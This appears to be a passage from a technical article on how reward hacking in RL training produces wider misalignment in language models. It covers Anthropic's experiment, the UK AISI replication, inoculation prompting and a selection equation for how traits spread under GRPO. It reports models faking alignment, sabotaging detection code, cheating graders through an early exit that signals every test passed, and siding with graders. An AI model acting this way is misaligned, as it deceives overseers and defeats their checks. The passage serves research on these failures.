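The researchers told a pre-trained model about possible exploits, through synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then ran RL on programming environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew to be exploitable. One exploit ended the program early with a signal that every test had passed. They then tested the model in situations unrelated to passing tests.

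The model learned to exploit the training environments, as intended, but it also showed other behaviours that those environments had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious actors in the tests and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about how to appear aligned while hiding its real aims. When it worked as a coding agent on the research project's own software, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts, in ways that would have made exploitation harder to detect.

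Safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chat-style tests, but the model remained misaligned in agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

The experiment shows what can happen once exploitation dominates training, but it doesn't measure how often that happens in normal development. The researchers chose vulnerable environments and told the policy how to exploit them. Without that help, a policy might take much longer to find the exploits, and a developer might notice them first.

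The UK AI Security Institute's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced both versions of the experiment outside Anthropic. The most extreme cases came from models that learned about exploits from a prompt, while some of the models trained on synthetic documents had a higher overall rate of misalignment. Misalignment was more common in runs without an added penalty, where the model reasoned about the exploit before using it. The effect therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's models or its private environments, although it was limited, as the "(Some)" in the title suggests.

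One of the most misaligned models that the UK AI Security Institute produced was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model from the document-trained version of its experiment. Exploitation can therefore make an Olmo model misaligned, even though Ai2's own RLVR did not make Olmo 3 measurably more reward-seeking. The two experiments measured different things, and the Institute's model had already been trained on documents about exploits, but the results suggest that RL's wider effects depend heavily on whether it rewards cheating.

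### Telling the model that exploitation is allowed

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that they could remove most of the misalignment by telling the model in the training prompt that exploiting the reward is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. One version of the prompt stated only that the task was to make the grading script pass. The model still exploited the reward in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment fell by 75% to 90%.

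The proposed explanation is that permission changes what the exploit means. Under an ordinary prompt, a model that cheats is disobeying its instructions, and RL reinforces the disobedience along with the cheating. When the prompt allows the exploit, the same code follows the instructions, and the policy gradient raises the probability of the exploit given such a prompt. How far this spreads to other prompts and behaviours depends on what the model treats as similar.

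Inoculation prompting leaves the reward flawed, so the model still learns to pass tests without solving problems, and developers who want working software also have to fix the environment. They also have to remove the permission to cheat when people use the model, or it will have a reason to go on cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe the remedy as partial and cite later work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which it still led to undesirable generalisation. Inoculation prompting may do little about reward-seeking, because a model with permission to exploit its grader still practises working out what the grader accepts.

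### How training makes a trait more common

Most explanations of why a trait spreads during RL have been verbal. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it across RL pipelines and models. They aim to identify the pressure behind a misaligned trait so that developers can remove the cause instead of training against the symptom.

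The most basic of these pressures follows from the policy gradient. The calculation here is the selection equation of evolutionary biology applied to rollouts, which is simpler than a full decomposition and is not TSD's own formula. Suppose that a share q of the rollouts for a prompt show some trait, such as reasoning about the grader. Let A₊ be the average advantage of rollouts with the trait and A₋ the average without it. If each update changes a rollout's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, with step size η, then

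Δq ≈ η · q(1 − q) · (A₊ − A₋).

For example, suppose 10% of rollouts reason about the grader and succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. The difference in mean-centred advantage is then 0.1, and q, the share of rollouts that reason about the grader, rises by 0.009η per update. Once q reaches 50%, the same difference raises it by 0.025η per update.

If rollouts with and without the trait score equally well, A₊ equals A₋ and the direct pressure on the trait is zero. Training then does not favour an honest policy over a reward-seeking one that behaves identically. Højmark and colleagues give this as a reason reward-seeking may be hard to remove. Direct pressure towards reward-seeking arises when the grader rewards something the designers did not intend, or when thinking about the grader helps a model meet legitimate requirements.

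Group-relative training makes these comparisons within each prompt, which can give a very different result from pooling rollouts across prompts. Suppose a policy solves an easy prompt 90% of the time and shows the trait in 80% of its attempts, but solves a hard prompt 10% of the time and shows the trait in 20%. Within each prompt, the trait makes no difference to success. But if equal numbers of attempts at both prompts are pooled, 74% of the rollouts with the trait succeed, compared with 26% of those without it. GRPO subtracts each prompt's mean reward, so it puts no direct pressure on the trait, though a developer who looked at the pooled rollouts might conclude that training was rewarding it.

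The equation leaves out the model's shared weights, through which rewarding one behaviour can make another more common. Anthropic's sabotage result must come from this kind of spillover, because the equation gives zero for behaviour that never occurs in the training rollouts.

### What carries over to group-relative training

| Result | How the model was trained |
|---|---|
| o3 sided with the grader more often as RL continued | RL, undisclosed algorithm |
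| Three gpt-oss-120b copies favoured a chosen authority | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 showed no increase in reward-seeking | GRPO variant |
| Cheating on programming tasks led to sabotage | Anthropic's production RL, undisclosed algorithm |

The selection equation doesn't depend on where the baseline comes from, so the direct pressure towards a rewarded trait should be similar under PPO and GRPO. The spillover depends on the model's shared weights, which all these methods update. Group-relative training is therefore unlikely to be immune to emergent misalignment, but the o3 and Anthropic figures can't be used to estimate how strongly a GRPO run would produce it.

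Group comparisons also limit how quickly GRPO can remove a trait that has already spread. If 99% of rollouts reason about the grader, most groups of eight will contain only rollouts that do so, and subtracting the group mean cancels any penalty for it in those groups.
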